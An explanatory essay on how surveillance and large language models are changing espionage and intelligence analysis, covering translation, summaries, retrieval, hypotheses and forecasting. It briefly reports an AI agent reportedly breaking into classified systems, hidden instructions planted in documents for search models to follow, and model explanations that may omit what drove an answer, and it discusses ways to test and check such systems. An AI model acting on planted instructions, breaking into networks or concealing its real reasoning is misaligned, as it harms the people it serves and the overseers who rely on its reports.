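The abundance of data that helps analysts also endangers spies. Joshi says the hijacked cameras in Taiwan and South Korea are among more than a billion cameras worldwide. These cameras are part of ubiquitous technical surveillance, the constant recording of people by cameras, phones, border systems and databases, which makes it hard for spies to work undetected.

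In CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, Emily Harding explains how this exposes an operation. In 2010 a team from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, killed a senior member of Hamas in Dubai. The Emirati authorities compared camera footage with travel and phone records and identified the team within a month. Harding argues that with face recognition, a security service could use one picture of a suspected officer meeting a source to trace where the officer had been, and with whom, for the past ten years. This would work only if somebody had kept the footage and was willing to share it. False identities have also become harder to sustain, because biometric passports tie a traveller to one name and an invented person has no long history on social media.

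The Economist nevertheless defended human spying in its July 2024 leader. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA until 2014, goes further and argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more valuable. He first argues that if AI gives every country cheap and excellent technical collection, none will gain much of an advantage from it, and a well-placed human source will be worth more by comparison. Such a source might report a leader's intentions or the contents of a computer with no outside connection.

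His second argument is about deception. If an enemy generates ten fake phone calls for every real one, only one intercepted call in 11 is genuine, and an eavesdropper may be unable to tell which. An agent on the inside might know which calls were real, even without knowing what the callers said.

Mulligan also expects AI to make electronic messages less trustworthy and possibly less secure. Spies could then fall back on old methods such as the dead drop, in which one person leaves material in a hidden place for another to collect.

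Some of Mulligan's own evidence weakens the second argument. He warns that agents can use language models to invent plausible reports, and that people with no access to secrets can use the models to pose as agents. Human sources would help an agency sort true information from false only if it could first check the sources.

One objection to the third argument is that a camera may film the dead drop. Mulligan replies with the example of a spy who hides a memory card in a paper cup and throws it on the ground. Scores of people in any city drop cups every day, so a security service cannot investigate them all. The base-rate problem therefore helps the spy here, but it stops helping once the service suspects the spy and can examine every cup he or she drops.

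For that reason Mulligan expects a bigger role for officers who work without diplomatic cover, and wants agencies to guard their officers' identities more closely. Harding's account suggests that this will be difficult. Even if human intelligence becomes more valuable, agencies may not be able to collect more of it, and Mulligan accepts that the supply could fall.

Joshi's strongest example of a secret that public data could not replace is the Russian war plans, which came from intercepts. The example supports secret collection in general, but gives little indication of whether the next such secret will come from a human spy.

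## Language models for translation and analysis

Intercepts like those that revealed Russia's war plans are of little use to analysts who cannot understand them, so agencies tried early on to automate translation. Large language models now translate, summarise reports, search files, suggest explanations and make forecasts. The Economist covered this change in a 2024 podcast with Joshi and in a 2025 article that he may have written. Most of the evidence on how the models fail comes from other sources.

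### Translation

The NSA and GCHQ had to transcribe Soviet phone calls before translating them into English, and any transcription mistake carried over into the translation. Early software did neither job well, which is why one European service still relied on native speakers in the 2000s. *Spy agencies have big hopes for AI* also reported GCHQ's concern that voice-recognition software might work better for some groups than for others, which would lead agencies to misunderstand some communities' calls more often.

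Older translation software only translated text, whereas a language model can also explain what a slang phrase implies or write a reply in the same dialect. The best-documented example in espionage comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Someone working in line with the Chinese government's aims, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur military units. Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic describes attempts at recruitment but doesn't report that any succeeded.

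The operator also told Claude to play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages. That is a weak check, because a model that misunderstands a phrase while translating may misunderstand it again while reviewing. A human linguist is a better checker but has limited time. Suppose a model seriously mistranslates 1% of 10,000 calls. Linguists who recheck 100 random calls will find, on average, one of the 100 bad translations. That gives them a rough idea of the error rate but leaves about 99 mistakes in the files, so they should also check the original of any call that a decision depends on.

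### The race to adopt the models

Joshi's podcast appearance says less about language models than its title, *SpookGPT*, suggests. The other guests were Hockenhull, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth of America's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite pictures, and Tanja Lange, a cryptographer. The Economist's summary does not mention language models. A line on its topic page *Artificial intelligence*, apparently about the same episode, mentions technologies "from shortwave radio to AI". Neither gives Joshi's opinion of language models. In the Technology Quarterly of the same month, the clearest example of AI at work is Primer's warning.

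The 2025 article discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a world-class language model on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. According to the text in Mint, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that America's 18 intelligence agencies and organisations had been "caught off guard". The Biden administration was already worried in 2024 that Chinese spies and soldiers might adopt AI faster. It had told the agencies, the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to experiment more boldly and work more closely with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

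The Economist reported that every American intelligence agency was using language models widely by the summer of 2025. Microsoft had announced that spy agencies could use 26 of its cloud products, and Anthropic had launched a version of Claude for national-security work. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200m each for "agentic" models, which break a task into steps and can control other devices. Much of the early use was simpler, with chatbots processing top-secret data. The Economist also reported that xAI's chatbot had briefly identified itself as Hitler after a faulty update. Agencies that rely on outside suppliers therefore need to test each update before their analysts use it.

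Warner's remark shows that American agencies had failed to foresee a Chinese company's progress. It does not show that China's spies were ahead of America's in using AI. Tim Fist, an American policy researcher, told Congress that DeepSeek had open-sourced its two new models, so Americans could use them too. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's progress also surprised many national-security officials. In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had again narrowed the gap with America's faster than intelligence agencies expected.

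American politics has since made the supply of models less predictable. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported that by early March 2026 Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Yet by May the NSA was testing the company's Mythos model, people familiar with the work told Defense One (2026). In June the administration blocked foreign access to Mythos and another advanced model, Fable. Allied government agencies lost their access without warning, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that by August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models and had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme.

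In March 2026 Senator Warner's office (2026) criticised the Pentagon's new AI strategy for promoting rapid adoption with "clear disregard" for legal oversight and proper testing. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the criticism is also relevant to intelligence work.

Evidence of Chinese adoption is patchier, and much of it comes from Anthropic. A Chinese unit that gathered intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and wrote a manual so colleagues could do the same. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally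 changed whom governments targeted.

These cases show how much the offices produced, but not how much of it was right. Anthropic could see only people who used Claude, so an agency running a Chinese model on its own computers would not appear in the report. Banning an account also does not necessarily stop an operation. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, and the state's intelligence service then ran it with a different model on local machines. The evidence leaves little doubt that both America and China use language models for intelligence, but it cannot show which uses them better.

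### Summaries and searches

To summarise 40 reports on a border dispute, an agency will usually want retrieval-augmented generation rather than a chatbot alone. Software first finds relevant passages, then gives them to the model with the question. This makes invented facts less likely, because the model can draw on the passages, and lets the analyst trace each claim to its source. American rules require this sourcing, as well as objectivity and political independence. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research proposal from an American air force unit, describes models with retrieval as "exceptionally good" at quick overviews. It then asks how anyone could verify that their summaries meet the rules.

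Checking a summary's citations will expose invented claims and real passages that do not support the sentences citing them. To find what the summary left out, somebody has to read a sample of the original reports in full.

People can also slant summaries on purpose. Anthropic found a Chinese operation, probably run by a contractor for government clients, that used Claude to turn foreign news into official briefings. The operators told Claude to change "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put scare quotes around "human rights violations". Because the slant came from the instructions, a test of the model's accuracy might not catch it. An official who read only the briefings would learn more about the government's own line than about foreign opinion.

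Language models that search for information can retrieve planted text. By 2024 thousands of American analysts were using a chatbot that drew on open-source data, according to an Associated Press interview carried by SecurityWeek. An adversary can publish false stories for such a system to find, or hide instructions in a document, hoping the model will follow them. Robert Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, warns that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation.

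NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral, about false claims that Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-aligned outlets had spread about the war in Iran. Le Chat repeated the falsehoods 50% of the time in English and 56.6% of the time in French, according to *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026). The questions all concerned known falsehoods, so the error rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. The French armed forces ministry uses Mistral, but told NewsGuard that its customised tool was completely different.

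An agency can test its search system by putting marked documents into the files and counting how many the model finds. It can also remove a suspect document and repeat the question. If the conclusion changes, it depended on that document, and the analyst needs to find out who wrote it.

A model can also leak secrets within an agency. Officers can normally read only the files they need, but a model with access to everything might reveal a protected source to an officer who isn't allowed to see the file. The software must therefore check the officer's permissions before it retrieves anything, so that the model never receives files the officer can't read. On low-side (unclassified) systems, questions sent to a supplier's computers could themselves reveal sensitive information.

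Keeping the model on a classified network helps only if the network is secure. According to the IBTimes UK headline, the NSA's chief reportedly said that Mythos broke into "almost all" of America's classified systems within hours. Democracy Now!'s *“Five Eyes” Intelligence Alliance Warns AI Models Pose Huge Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) cites an Economist report of a break-in by an Anthropic AI agent. In December 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* relayed a report that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI tool to enter American intelligence networks, including classified ones.

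### Hypotheses and hidden reasoning

An analyst can also ask a model why an army has moved its field hospitals, or what evidence would undermine the favoured explanation. TechSpot reported that by 2024 the CIA and MI6 had built models to "red team" their operations, meaning to look for weaknesses as an enemy would. A poor suggestion does little harm if the analyst tests it properly, for instance by working out what each explanation predicts and looking for evidence that fits only one. The danger is that she considers only the explanations the model lists and overlooks others.

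Inconsistent answers are easier to detect. In *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, Adam C and Carter (2024) described chatbots that got logic problems right or wrong depending on the prompt. Adam C was GCHQ's chief data scientist. According to Wavell Room's *AI Spy*, he also co-wrote a report which found that chatbots could replace only "extremely junior" analysts. The models have improved and this verdict is out of date, but it is still worth asking the same question in several ways, because differing answers are a warning. Answers that agree may still all be wrong for the same reason.

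Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with because a model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may omit what influenced the result. An analyst can change one detail that should not matter, such as the name of the officer who filed a report, and see whether the conclusion changes. An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that once a model has objectives, room to act and access to secrets, the agency must check whether the model is doing the job the agency thinks it is doing, as well as whether its answers are accurate.

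The CIA is moving ahead anyway. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that AI "co-workers" would be part of all its analytic platforms within two years. They will help to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year. Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", as Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported. But he disclosed that the CIA had used AI to produce its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), though this doesn't show that the report was any good.

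Articles in the CIA's journal go further. Grunspan and colleagues propose three phases, in which AI first handles routine tasks, then collaborates with officers, and finally becomes a "strategic partner" that helps shape what adversaries do. They offer no trial results. In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which is risky unless every reader can distinguish the synthetic data from what a source reported. Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects mainly to the final phase, because an agency that tries to shape events may find it harder to assess them objectively.

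In *AI and expertise*, a later article in the journal, William Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an agency to observe and interpret what they cannot see for themselves. If an analyst relies on a model, decision-makers should know which judgments came from the analyst. Dover expects analysts to spend more of their time finding the machine's errors, and worries that they will lose skills. Analysts who rarely write an assessment from scratch may become worse at spotting a bad one.

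### Forecasts and deception

Forecasting is the easiest of these tasks to score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI bots try to predict public events.

Such contests work because every question has a deadline and a clear result, so the organisers can compare many forecasts with what happened. One common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance gets a penalty of 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The average penalty over hundreds of questions shows how good a forecaster is. Rhombus Power, the contractor that forecast Russia's invasion, told Fortune that it also alerts governments to imminent North Korean missile launches. Launches happen often enough for its customers to measure how accurate those alerts are.

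Intelligence agencies often face a different sort of question, such as whether a leader has decided to attack, and the leader may be faking the evidence. The formula for screening a population still applies if the base rate is the chance of an attack before any troops move, the detection rate is the chance of seeing troop movements if an attack is coming, and the false-positive rate is the chance of seeing them if no attack is coming.

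With invented values of 20% for the base rate, 90% for the detection rate and 30% for the false-positive rate, the movements raise the estimated chance of an attack from 20% to 43%. If the leader often stages the same movements as a bluff, so that the false-positive rate is also 90%, the chance stays at 20% and the movements give the agency no evidence either way. A model that learned the false-positive rate from years of genuine exercises would still estimate 43%. A well-placed human source might reveal the bluff, which is one reason *Espionage in Our AI Future* emphasizes testing sources over time so strongly.

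A correct forecast will also look wrong if a government publishes an enemy's plan and the enemy calls off the attack in response. An agency's best evidence may be a single secret report, whose value depends on the reliability of its source, something no public forecaster has had to judge.

The difference is one of degree, because public questions about wars also involve leaders who lie. Human analysts also make mistakes, as they did about Ukraine. A fairer test would give analysts and models the same secret files on past crises, including some in which the adversary had lied, and score both. The agency would have to choose crises whose outcomes never became public, or that ended after the model was trained. Otherwise the model might reproduce the outcome from its training data.
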